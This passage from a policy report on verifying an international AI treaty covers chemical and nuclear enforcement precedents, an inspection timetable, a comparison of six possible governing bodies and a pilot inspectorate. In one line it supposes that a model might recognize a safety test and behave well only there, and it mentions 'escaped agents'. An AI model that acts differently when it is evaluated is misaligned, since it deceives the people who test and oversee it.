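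But Syria's declaration was incomplete, and investigators blamed government forces for later sarin and chlorine attacks. When the Security Council endorsed the disarmament plan in 2013, it said it would impose measures if Syria broke the rules, but in February 2017 Russia and China vetoed sanctions over chlorine attacks. The sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun followed in April. Three days later, the United States, acting alone and on its own intelligence, fired cruise missiles at a Syrian air base. International investigators took more than six months to name the Syrian government as responsible.

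The OPCW could impose only a mild penalty. After its new team blamed the Syrian air force for the Ltamenah attacks, the council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons. Syria did not, and in April 2021 the members voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend its rights. Syria could no longer vote, sit on the council or hold office in the organization, the Oman Observer reported. Syria was the first member to receive this sanction, and there is little sign that the suspension changed Bashar al-Assad's behavior.

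Inspectors made much more progress after Assad's government fell in December 2024. They visited 23 suspected sites and collected more than 6,000 documents (Asharq Al-Awsat's *Syria Pledges Full Cooperation With OPCW*). Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026) reports that Syria had never declared the 42 bombs it destroyed this August, so the inspectors' old doubts were justified. The new government wanted its membership rights back, and the council restored them by consensus in July, in a decision with 67 sponsors (Abdulghany, in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*). Losing these rights evidently matters more to a government that wants foreign approval than to one fighting for survival.

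### Why inspectors should not decide penalties

A technical finding is a judgment about probability, while a penalty also depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Let $p$ be the probability that a state is guilty, $W$ the harm from punishing an innocent state and $M$ the harm from letting a violator off. Punishment does more good than harm on average if

$$p>\frac{W}{W+M}.$$

If punishing an innocent state would be four times as harmful as excusing a guilty one, members should act when the probability of guilt is above 80%. If it would be 19 times as harmful, perhaps because the penalty could break up the agreement, the probability must be above 95%. In the earlier example with 40 sites, about 89% of those that failed two independent checks were violators, which is enough in the first case but not in the second. Inspectors can estimate $p$, but they have no special knowledge of $W$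 and $M$, which depend on alliances, trade and the risk of war.

Combining the two decisions would also put more pressure on the staff. If a finding automatically cut off a country's chip supply, governments on both sides would try to influence how inspectors read a power meter. Inspectors who disliked the penalty might demand more proof than usual before reporting anything.

If staff make the findings and members decide the consequences, members may ignore a finding or hold it until a better moment, as the IAEA's board did for 15 months. It would help to require the staff to publish their finding by a fixed day, even if members object, with their level of confidence and a summary that omits trade secrets. The council should then have to hold a recorded vote within a week. The snapback rule still works with this separation, because a government's complaint starts the penalty and inspectors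 only supply evidence.

### Five responses and two hard targets

*Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) points out that the IAEA and the OPCW depend on their members and the Security Council for any serious penalty. An AI body would probably be in the same position. Its members could respond to a violation in five main ways, but most of these work poorly against the two countries that matter most.

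| Response | Ordinary member | Violator with a veto, such as China | Violator that dominates the chip supply, such as the United States |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Publication | Works, if the state cares about its reputation | Works, if staff need no vote | The same |
| Loss of membership benefits | Costly for states that need training and test tools | Weak | Weak |
| Chip or cloud restrictions | Strong | Partial, and weaker as China makes its own chips | Almost none |
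| Matching suspension by other members | Weak, because few of them compete with it | Useful if the United States takes part | Useful only if China takes part |
| Security Council referral | Possible, unless an ally has a veto | Leads to debate but not sanctions | The same |

A permanent member can veto sanctions against itself. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from certain votes on peaceful settlement, but not from votes on sanctions or the use of force. Russia's case under the chemical weapons treaty shows how this affects enforcement against a powerful violator. In 2024 the United States determined that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine and imposed its own sanctions, but when Wasil wrote that November, the OPCW had not officially investigated the alleged violations.

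Referral can still force a public debate. The veto doesn't apply to procedural votes, so the Security Council was able to meet on Iran in June 2026 after an 11 to 2 vote, despite Russian and Chinese objections, according to the United Nations. The General Assembly must also hold a debate within ten working days of any veto, though it cannot overturn one (Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026)).

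Dominating the chip supply chain also helps protect a country from punishment, even if it has no veto. Members that refused to trade with the Netherlands, for example, would lose access to ASML's machines and could not build advanced chip factories, so they would hesitate to punish a Dutch violation by cutting off trade.

Matching suspension is the most promising response to a violation by either leading power, because it requires neither a majority nor control over chips. If China hid a training run, the United States could release its own companies from the 30-day wait before new runs, without owing the compensation that the escape clause normally requires. It should keep declaring its runs and admitting inspectors, since the other members did nothing wrong and still need the information. If a year's lead is worth 12 points, as in the harder version of the restraint-or-race game, skipping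 a 30-day wait recovers only about 1 point. Matching can therefore offset a short lead, but to offset a long one, the United States would have to leave the agreement.

### Is verification useless without enforcement?

Skeptics can point to Iran, where inspectors established a breach and then lost their access, and to Syria, where inspectors named the attackers but the government stayed in power for years. And in the basic game where states choose between restraint and racing, information has no deterrent effect if it leads to no response.

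Verification can be useful even if the body has no power to punish. It removed most of Syria's chemical weapons stockpile without Security Council sanctions. Until June 2025, inspectors told every government how much enriched uranium Iran had, and Iran's opponents now have to plan with an old figure. Evidence that rivals are complying is also useful to a state that races only out of fear. Once members have reliable evidence, they can also respond individually.

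There is little evidence that threatened penalties drive states away. The study of environmental treaties found no sign that enforcement provisions discouraged states from joining, and Syria stayed in the chemical treaty after losing its rights. Iran did reduce its cooperation after successive resolutions, and its officials say they will accept inspections only as part of a wider diplomatic deal (Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026)). But the bombing came between the first of those resolutions and Iran's refusal to admit inspectors, and it probably damaged cooperation far more than the resolutions did.

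The risk that penalties will drive members out is more serious for the United States and China, because either could leave with little immediate harm to itself. Automatic heavy penalties would probably keep both from joining. Members could start with mild responses, state exactly what would end each one, and never use a penalty that reduces inspectors' access. For example, they could suspend a state's voting rights rather than expel it, since expulsion would reduce that access.

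### An undeclared training run, day by day

Suppose a company in the sample agreement starts a training run at the compute threshold without declaring it. On the tenth day, a power meter shows the rhythm of training at a site whose chips are supposed to be serving users. The treaty sets the following timetable, counted from the alert:

1. **Day 0.** Staff notify the national authority, and the company must preserve its records at all sites.
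2. **Day 2.** The state's explanation is due. If it says the work is military, or says nothing, the process continues.
3. **Day 4.** Inspectors enter the site and re-run samples of the recorded work on the secure computer.
4. **Day 6.** If the samples don't match either, the company must save its progress and pause the disputed work. The pause ends when the council votes.
5. **Day 16.** The state and the company receive a draft finding and have five days to comment.
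6. **Day 23.** Staff publish the finding.
7. **Day 30.** The council must have voted on whether the state broke its promise and on any response.

Whether 30 days is fast enough depends on how many sites the violator uses.

| | One site | All six Chinese sites | All 30 American sites |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length of the run | 231 days | 39 days | 8 days |
| Share finished at the alert | 4% | 26% | All |
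| Share finished at the pause | 7% | 41% | All |
| Share finished at the vote, if there is no pause | 17% | All | All |

Existing procedures would be much slower. If every step took as long as the Chemical Weapons Convention allows, the final inspection report would arrive about 49 days after the alert, and any debate on penalties would come after that. A run at a single site would be a quarter finished by the time the report arrived. The 454 days between the finding on Iran and its referral are almost twice the length of the whole run.

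The pause matters most when a state uses several sites, because without it a run on all six Chinese sites would end about a day before the vote. The pause also strengthens deterrence, because a violator stopped early loses what it would have gained and still faces the penalty.

At the error rates used above, about one in nine pauses will hit an innocent company. Idling 50,000 chips for 24 days would cost roughly $58 million if each chip rents for $2 an hour, or less if the company can give them other declared work. The body could repay the company from its yearly chip fees. Idling six sites of that size would cost about $346 million, several times what those fees bring in, so members would have to set aside more money or insure the risk.

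A government could also tell the company to keep going. The meter would show this within a day, and the staff could report it without waiting for their full finding. Other members could then begin a matching suspension immediately, before the violator's lead grew.

None of this would stop the eight-day run, because it ends before the alert. The body could still demand that outsiders test the finished model before anyone, including the company's own staff, uses it. It is uncertain whether the United States would comply, because China is the only member that could match its lead, and China has a fifth as many sites.

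## Six possible bodies compared on the same features

The 30-day timetable assumes a body that both the United States and China have joined, with inspectors who can enter a data center within four days. No government is building such a body, but six arrangements, some of which already exist, could grow into something like it.

The ratings in the table describe each arrangement as its backers could plausibly build it within a few years. The World AI Cooperation Organization already has a founding agreement, so its ratings are based instead on what its members have announced. The compute shares are the UN panel's estimates of 75% for the United States, 15% for China and 10% for everyone else.

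| Body | Share of leading compute | Checkable commitments | Access the inspected party can't block | Protection of secrets | Speed of rule change | Consequences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Universal UN agency | Up to 100%, but at most 10% if both leading powers refuse inspections | Probably vague | Weak | Difficult with 193 members | Years | Publication and Security Council debate |
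| World AI Cooperation Organization | A little over 15% | None announced | None announced | Untested | Unknown | None announced |
| Coalition of willing states | At most 10% | Can be precise | Good at members' own sites | Good among allies | Months | Loss of market access |
| US–China agreement | 90% | Can be precise | Only while both want the deal | Difficult between rivals | Months, if both agree | Matching suspension |
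| Network of AI safety institutes | 75% to 85% | None, since it develops tests | None, since developers must consent | Good | Weeks | None |
| Certification of national regulators | Depends on who joins | Good for laws and case files | Weak if the government is cheating | Good, because secrets stay at home | About a year | Trade restrictions |

Coverage limits what good inspections can achieve. If hidden training runs are distributed in proportion to compute, a body that covers a share $c$ of the world's compute and catches a fraction $d$ of the hidden runs on its territory will catch $cd$ of the total. Ten site visits and 26 re-runs a year gave a detection rate of about 44%. At that rate, a US–China body would catch 40% of the world's hidden runs, and a coalition with 10% of the compute would catch about 4%. Even perfect inspectors could not raise the coalition's figure above 10%, and it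 would probably be lower because violators would avoid the inspected sites.

### A universal UN agency

The UN General Assembly has created two AI institutions, both described in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members and a three-year mandate, and publishes a yearly report. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting open to all 193 member states. It first took place in Geneva in July and currently has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

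Turning the panel into a verifying body would probably damage it. Its co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, made no policy recommendations because they thought recommendations would politicize the evidence. A verifying body might have to accuse a member state of breaking a promise, which would politicize the evidence far more.

A scientific panel can lead to a treaty without enforcing one, as happened with climate change. Governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in 1988, received its first report in 1990 and signed a framework treaty in 1992. That was quick by treaty standards. But the climate treaty relies on governments' own reports, which experts review, and gives nobody the right to inspect a power plant. An AI treaty that grew out of the UN panel could easily end up relying on governments' own reports too, with no right of inspection.

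The General Assembly can create an office by majority vote, but it can't oblige a state to admit inspectors, so each state would have to accept that duty separately. A universal agency could therefore have 193 members but be able to inspect far fewer. The United States took part in the Geneva dialogue only at working level, and its representative spoke mainly about AI adoption and economic growth.

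Most governments also seem to want help with skills, infrastructure and access to AI more than they want inspectors. In the more than 1,500 written submissions that the organizers received before the Geneva meeting, governments were the only group to rank this kind of help, known as capacity-building, first. Most other groups put safety first. This need not rule out verification, since the IAEA also attracted members by promising help with civilian nuclear technology. But a UN agency that followed its members' wishes would put training regulators ahead of inspecting data centers.

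It would also be slow. According to Tanner and colleagues, the panel estimates that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months, which means it multiplies by 3.3 to 8 between annual reports. The panel plans to publish shorter briefs between those reports, including one on how well governance instruments work, which would be useful to treaty drafters.

A universal agency's main advantage is that countries without frontier developers would have a say in it. It would be well suited to collecting incident reports from victims and publishing findings that don't depend on the US or Chinese government's word. Neither job requires those governments to give inspectors access to a data center.

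### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's organization is the only one of the six with its own founding treaty. Ministers and other representatives signed it in Shanghai on July 16, 2026, almost a year after China proposed it. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes an independent intergovernmental organization, based in Shanghai, that will promote cooperation and keep AI development "beneficial, safe and fair".

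Of the 29 founding signatories, 12 were Asian and 10 were African (Stan (2026), *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*). The others included Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela, Russia, Belarus and Serbia. Digital Policy Alert's *Algeria* also lists Indonesia and South Africa as signatories. Eight more countries signed at the end of July: Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica (Fudan University (2026), *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*).

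By November 9, China's foreign ministry counted 38 founding members (Cao and Sun, 2026, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*). China was the first to ratify, and its spokesman said the next task was to get the organization running. Russia's government accepted the agreement later that month and told its foreign ministry to notify China (Kazakov, 2026, *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*). China therefore seems to keep the official record of which states have joined.

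None of the announced functions involves checking what members do. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a group of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities, gives the three main functions as harmonizing technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source AI. China's foreign ministry adds practical cooperation and capacity-building for developing countries. These are roughly what governments asked for in the UN consultation, which may explain why the membership grew so quickly. They are easy for a member to promise, and the 38 signatures are little evidence of how many of these countries would accept inspectors.

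A government considering membership should check the agreement for four things the official descriptions leave out: how members vote, who pays, how a member leaves, and whether the staff can demand information from members. The last matters most for verification. A right to ask about a serious incident could later grow into a right to visit, as the IAEA's powers grew after Iraq. If the staff can only organize training and publish standards, members would have to negotiate a separate verification treaty.

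The headquarters location is another problem. The IAEA and the test-ban organization are in Vienna and the OPCW is in The Hague, so none of the three main weapons bodies depends for visas and office security on a country its inspectors most need to watch. If the headquarters were in Shanghai, the host country, China, would also have nearly all of the organization's leading compute. Inspectors who suspected a Chinese developer would be preparing to accuse the country that provided their visas and office security. Putting the inspection office in a smaller member state would reduce the problem, though China could still influence the budget.

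The organization could still help if China chose to use it. Beijing may find it easier to accept common incident forms or test methods from a body it founded than from one that Washington or Brussels designed. The members also aren't a closed bloc. Kazakhstan has signed the Shanghai agreement, the September call for control of frontier models, and an American declaration on AI supply chains. South Africa has signed the first two. Such countries could carry a technical standard from one group to another.

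### A coalition of willing states

The signatories of the September call, perhaps with Britain and France, could start writing precise rules soonest, because they largely agree on testing and incident reporting and would not have to wait for the United States or China. But so little of the leading compute is on their territory that they would have to rely on access to their markets for influence.

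Britain's plan for its 2027 G20 presidency, a single set of global safety standards, is more ambitious and harder to carry out. The standards would cover both leading powers, since both are G20 members. But the G20 works by consensus, so either power can remove a sentence it dislikes.

The best precedent is the Financial Stability Board, which also began in Britain. G20 leaders created it at the London summit of April 2009, during the financial crisis, to coordinate the rules for banks and other financial firms. It has no treaty, and its charter creates no legal obligations. Members agree to follow international standards and to let their peers review how well they do so. The leaders could set it up quickly because it built on an existing forum and the crisis had hurt nearly all their countries. This summer's AI incidents did much less harm, so Britain can't count on the same urgency.

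National supervisors, not the Financial Stability Board, inspect banks. Under the same division of labor in AI, an international body would review national regulators rather than inspect AI companies itself. This may be the most realistic goal for Britain, because the United States could describe peer review as cooperation between governments rather than the global governance it rejects.

Whatever Britain launches needs a permanent office, because a presidency lasts one year. The G7's Hiroshima process, under which companies voluntarily report how they manage AI risks, shows how quickly attention can fade. Tanner and colleagues note that G7 countries updated the process's reporting framework in May 2026, but that the texts their leaders adopted in June did not mention the process.

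#### The coalition that controls the chips

The United States already leads a coalition of willing states, Pax Silica, though it aims to secure the supply of chips, AI equipment and rare earths rather than to verify safety commitments. The United States launched it in December 2025. After a summit in June it had 24 signatories, including the Netherlands, Germany and the EU, and Taiwan has endorsed its principles separately. The coalition therefore includes or works with nearly all the governments whose companies make advanced chips and the machines that produce them.

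The State Department plans a digital platform that would record where chips and other AI equipment come from and speed up their shipment. It would start with Panama's ports and customs service and then expand to other members. The platform's purpose is commercial, and the coalition has promised nothing about safety. But a verifying body would want much the same records to compare chip sales with the chips members declared.

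Sharing those records would be a smaller concession for Washington than admitting inspectors. China would have good reason to object if only its rival's coalition held them. A neutral office could instead receive totals by country, without customers' names, and China could supply the same totals for chips its companies make.

### A US–China agreement, later opened to others

On September 26, after a three-day summit in Washington, the United States and China announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents. They also scheduled a dialogue on AI for November and agreed to strengthen crisis communication between their militaries (Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree* (2026)). The Chinese statement was a page long and had little detail. By the definitions used here, the channel counts as monitoring at most, because each government chooses what to tell the other and nobody checks what they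 report.

A communication channel between governments can take on more work over time. In 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in their capitals, partly to prevent a misunderstanding from starting a war. The centers soon carried routine notices required by the two countries' missile treaties, such as those about inspections and weapons that had moved. An AI incident channel could start by carrying warnings about escaped agents and later carry notices of large training runs.

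A channel also needs somebody to answer it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The two governments could reduce the risk of unanswered calls by sending a test message every week and requiring a reply within a few hours. They should also agree on what counts as an incident, or each will be tempted to report only the other side's incidents.

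A deal between two or three governments can be quick. In July 1963, American, British and Soviet negotiators took less than two weeks to agree on a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They then opened it to all countries, and most joined, though France and China did not. But the three governments had already spent about five years failing to agree on a complete ban, and they succeeded by leaving out underground tests, for which they could not agree on inspections.

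An AI version of that treaty would cover only what each side can see for itself. For example, the two governments could promise not to release the weights of models that fail an agreed biological weapons test, because anyone can download and test a released model. The promise would be worth having, but it would not cover what developers do in private. Negotiators could add inspected duties later, though that could take a long time. Underground nuclear tests, which the 1963 treaty did not ban, continued for decades.

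#### A draft that would stop the race

In November 2025, Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a much stricter draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The institute is an American nonprofit that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. The draft would have the United States and China lead a coalition that bans training above $10^{24}$ operations, a thousandth of the threshold at which the sample agreement requires a declaration. It would also prohibit some AI research and require monitoring of every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips.

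The number 16 sounds absurdly small, but it follows from the limit on training. If each chip performs $10^{15}$ useful operations per second, as in the sample agreement, 16 chips need

$$\frac{10^{24}}{16\times10^{15}}\approx 6.3\times10^{7}\ \text{seconds},$$

or about two years, to reach the limit. Someone with a cluster just too small to declare could therefore break the ban only very slowly. A site with 50,000 chips would need less than six hours. Inspectors couldn't arrive in time to interrupt that, so the big sites would need continuous monitoring of what the chips do, and much of that technology still needs development.

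Of the proposals considered here, this draft does the most to stop a dangerous model before anyone trains it, but it is also the most intrusive. Its monitoring would reach small university clusters, and its research limits would require inspectors to judge what scientists are working on, which leaves far fewer traces than a training run. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist yet, and they expect that new training methods could weaken it.

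The argument for preparing the draft anyway is that political will can appear suddenly after a disaster, when nobody has time to work out definitions. This seems right for the technical annexes but less convincing for the institutions, because negotiators will fight over votes and vetoes again regardless of the draft.

### The network of AI safety institutes

Britain, the United States and several other governments have created public institutes that test frontier models. Ten members formed an international network in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. In December 2025 the network changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name omits the word "safety", which the American institute had already dropped from its own.

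Of the six arrangements, only the network has members that already employ people who have tested frontier models. The members have run joint exercises, mainly to learn whether testers in different countries get comparable results from the same model. A treaty that requires testing before release needs comparable results, because otherwise a company could choose the country with the most convenient method.

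The American member, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI since 2024 and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. These agreements give it access to models from most leading American developers, but they are voluntary. An institute that depends on a company's goodwill for access will hesitate to publish a damaging finding, and it can't test a model that the company hasn't told it about.

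China isn't a member. At a UN-affiliated summit in July, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology launched its own initiative to pool testing methods and resources. Two sets of tests would be a nuisance for companies and a much bigger problem for a treaty, because each side could reject the other's results. A joint exercise on an open model would be an easy first step, since neither side would have to reveal anything confidential.

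*International Agreements on AI Safety*, a 2025 proposal by Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten, would give the institutes much more power. It recommends a "conditional" treaty, under which developers could train models above a compute threshold only with close oversight. Auditors would examine the models and the developer's information security and internal governance. The network of institutes would oversee these audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable.

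Unlike a permanent cap, a condition on training lets a developer continue if it improves its safeguards, and it doesn't require members to agree in advance on how much capability is too much. Each of the three audits can also catch problems the others miss. For instance, a model might recognize a safety test and behave well, but auditors couldn't judge from its behavior in the test whether thieves could steal its weights.

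A pause would require a judgment that a risk is "unacceptable", which is what a visiting inspector is least able to prove. The institutes also belong to governments, so if most of them voted to pause an American company and the American institute disagreed, the decision would look to the US government like foreign control of its leading industry. If each institute could pause only its own country's developers, the treaty would provide little protection against a government that wants to win a race. Unless China joined, Chinese developers could continue during any pause.

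If the institutes gained legal power, they could also lose the cooperation that makes them useful now. A company may hand over an early model to someone who will help fix it, but be much more guarded with someone who can shut down the project. Governments could separate the roles by having the institutes design tests and train testers while a different office demands access and reports violations. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarize wanted a similar arrangement, with independent evaluators beyond the institutes and more data from models in real use.

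### Certifying national regulators

The International AI Organization proposed by Trager and colleagues would certify national regulators and use trade to pressure states that failed. It would protect secrets better than the other inspection schemes because companies would show their code to their own government. It could develop from peer reviews under Britain's G20 plan.

The United States would be awkward to certify because an auditor would first have to work out which office to examine. June's executive order gives the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency the lead on early access to models, and leaves the standards institute that houses the American testing center in a consultative role. Under the order, the process for deciding which models it covers is classified. Tanner and colleagues add that the order never mentions testing and that its connection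 to the testing center is unclear. Foreign auditors can't assess whether a regulator chose the right models if the choice is secret, and an intelligence agency won't open its files to them.

A certificate can also go out of date while it is still valid. The EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems by 16 months this year. Those duties are separate from the rules for general-purpose models, but a government could delay those rules just as easily. A certificate should therefore lapse as soon as a state suspends or weakens the law it is based on, rather than at the next audit.

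Certification, like any audit of regulators, would do little to reassure the United States and China about each other. Adding direct re-runs of recorded work would help, but both governments would then have to accept some of the foreign inspection that certification was meant to avoid.

### Is a nuclear-style body the wrong model?

Some skeptics think all of these comparisons start from a false analogy. Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Diplomatic Academy of Russia's foreign ministry, considers an IAEA for AI unlikely. Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026) quotes him as saying that verifying a comprehensive ban is technically almost impossible. He points out that states may keep their most advanced work secret, that AI has a vast number of users, and that the same systems serve civilian and military purposes, spread fast and can be built into almost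 anything.

Most of these points apply to models that people already use. Nobody could inspect every computer that runs a downloaded model, and a treaty that required this would fail. But training a frontier model still takes thousands of chips, which inspectors can count with methods available now. The sample agreement therefore leaves ordinary users alone.

Kozyulin's point about secrecy is harder to answer. Governments will want to exempt military projects, and the same chips can be used for military and civilian work. Inspectors would then have to know how many chips are exempt without knowing what those chips do. A fixed military allowance, counted and sealed off from the declared chips, might be acceptable, but it would allow secret training on as many chips as it covers.

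Progress in training methods could also prove the skeptics right later. If the compute needed for a given capability fell by two thirds every year, a training run that now occupies a 50,000-chip site for 231 days would take less than a day at the same site after five years. A body that counted large data centers would then learn little about who could train such a model. So a body that tracks compute may be useful for only a limited time, though it could use that time to help states prepare for what comes next.

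Nuclear inspection took a long time to build, too. President Eisenhower proposed an atomic agency in 1953, and it opened in 1957. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which gave the agency most of its inspection work, took effect only in 1970, and it was 1997 before states agreed on stronger powers to look for undeclared sites. An AI body that took this long would come too late to be useful, so the founders of an AI body would have to do much of the technical work before they had a treaty.

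### Building the inspectorate before the treaty

The nuclear test ban shows how to do this. In 1976, at Sweden's suggestion, the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a Group of Scientific Experts to study how countries could share earthquake data to detect nuclear explosions. No ban was close at the time. The group worked for 20 years and ran three large trials:

- In 1984, participating countries sent one another measurements taken from their seismic records, using the network that already carried weather reports.
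- In 1991, they exchanged the full recordings, and four experimental data centers analyzed them. Coordinating four centers proved cumbersome.
- From 1995, stations sent data to a single prototype center near Washington. The treaty's permanent data center in Vienna later took over this work.

When governments negotiated the ban from 1994 to 1996, they already had a tested design for the monitoring network. The scientists spared the negotiators years of argument about what the instruments could do, but they did not bring about the treaty, which depended on the end of the Cold War.

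After the signing in 1996, member states set up a preparatory commission with its own staff and budget. It has completed about nine tenths of the 337 planned stations and laboratories. It also practices inspections that it is not yet allowed to carry out. In 2014, inspectors with about 150 tons of equipment spent five weeks in Jordan searching for signs of a fictional nuclear test. An exercise on that scale can reveal simple problems, such as equipment stuck at customs, that would ruin a real inspection.

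The weakness of this approach is that a provisional organization can stay provisional indefinitely. Thirty years after the signing, still nobody can order an on-site inspection. An AI treaty should let states that have ratified start inspecting one another while they wait for the rest to ratify. International law allows countries to apply a treaty provisionally, as Syria did with the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 for the month before its membership took effect.

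#### What an AI pilot would test

A pilot could begin in a few data centers whose owners volunteer, perhaps in Norway, Singapore and Kenya. It would need only contracts with the owners and permission from the host governments, not a treaty. Most of the calculations about the sample agreement rest on invented error rates, which a pilot could replace with measurements.

| Question | Trial | Result that would be good enough |
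| --- | --- | --- |
| Does honest work match when inspectors re-run it? | Re-run 3,000 pieces of genuine work | No mismatches, which would put the true rate below about 1 in 1,000 |
| How often do visits raise false alarms? | Make 59 visits to honest sites | No false alarms, which would put the rate below about 5% |
| Can inspectors find a hidden run? | Let a team of engineers hide 20 runs | At least 12 found |
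| Do inspections leak secrets? | Ask a rival team to identify the host's training method from ten options | No better than guessing, which would be right one time in ten |
| Do incident reports arrive on time? | Stage break-ins without warning the staff on duty | Nearly all reports within 72 hours |

The first two results would hold with 95% confidence. In the third trial, finding 12 of 20 hidden runs would give a detection rate of 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 36% to 81%. That whole interval is above the 34% needed to deter cheating in the version of the restraint-or-race game with false alarms. Finding ten would not be enough, because the interval would start at about 27%.

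The engineers who hide the runs should receive a bonus for each one the inspectors miss, so that they have a reason to avoid being caught. Even so, the pilot's hiding team would lack a government's resources, and volunteer hosts would have no reason to delay the inspectors' entry. Good results would therefore show that the methods work on a cooperative site, but bad results would be more informative, because a method that fails there would also fail against a state.

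The institutes' network could supply testers. The pilot should invite Chinese scientists from the start, even if their government sends them only as observers. The test-ban experts came from both sides of the Cold War, so neither side could later dismiss the methods as its rival's invention. Inspectors could also practice comparing chip counts with shipping records from Panama, if the State Department agreed to share them.

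Some of the work could start within months. Re-running 3,000 pieces of work would cost only about $600,000 in computing, if each used 100 chips for an hour at $2 per chip-hour. Building a secure computer that both American and Chinese engineers trust would take much longer, so the pilot's sponsors should start on that first.
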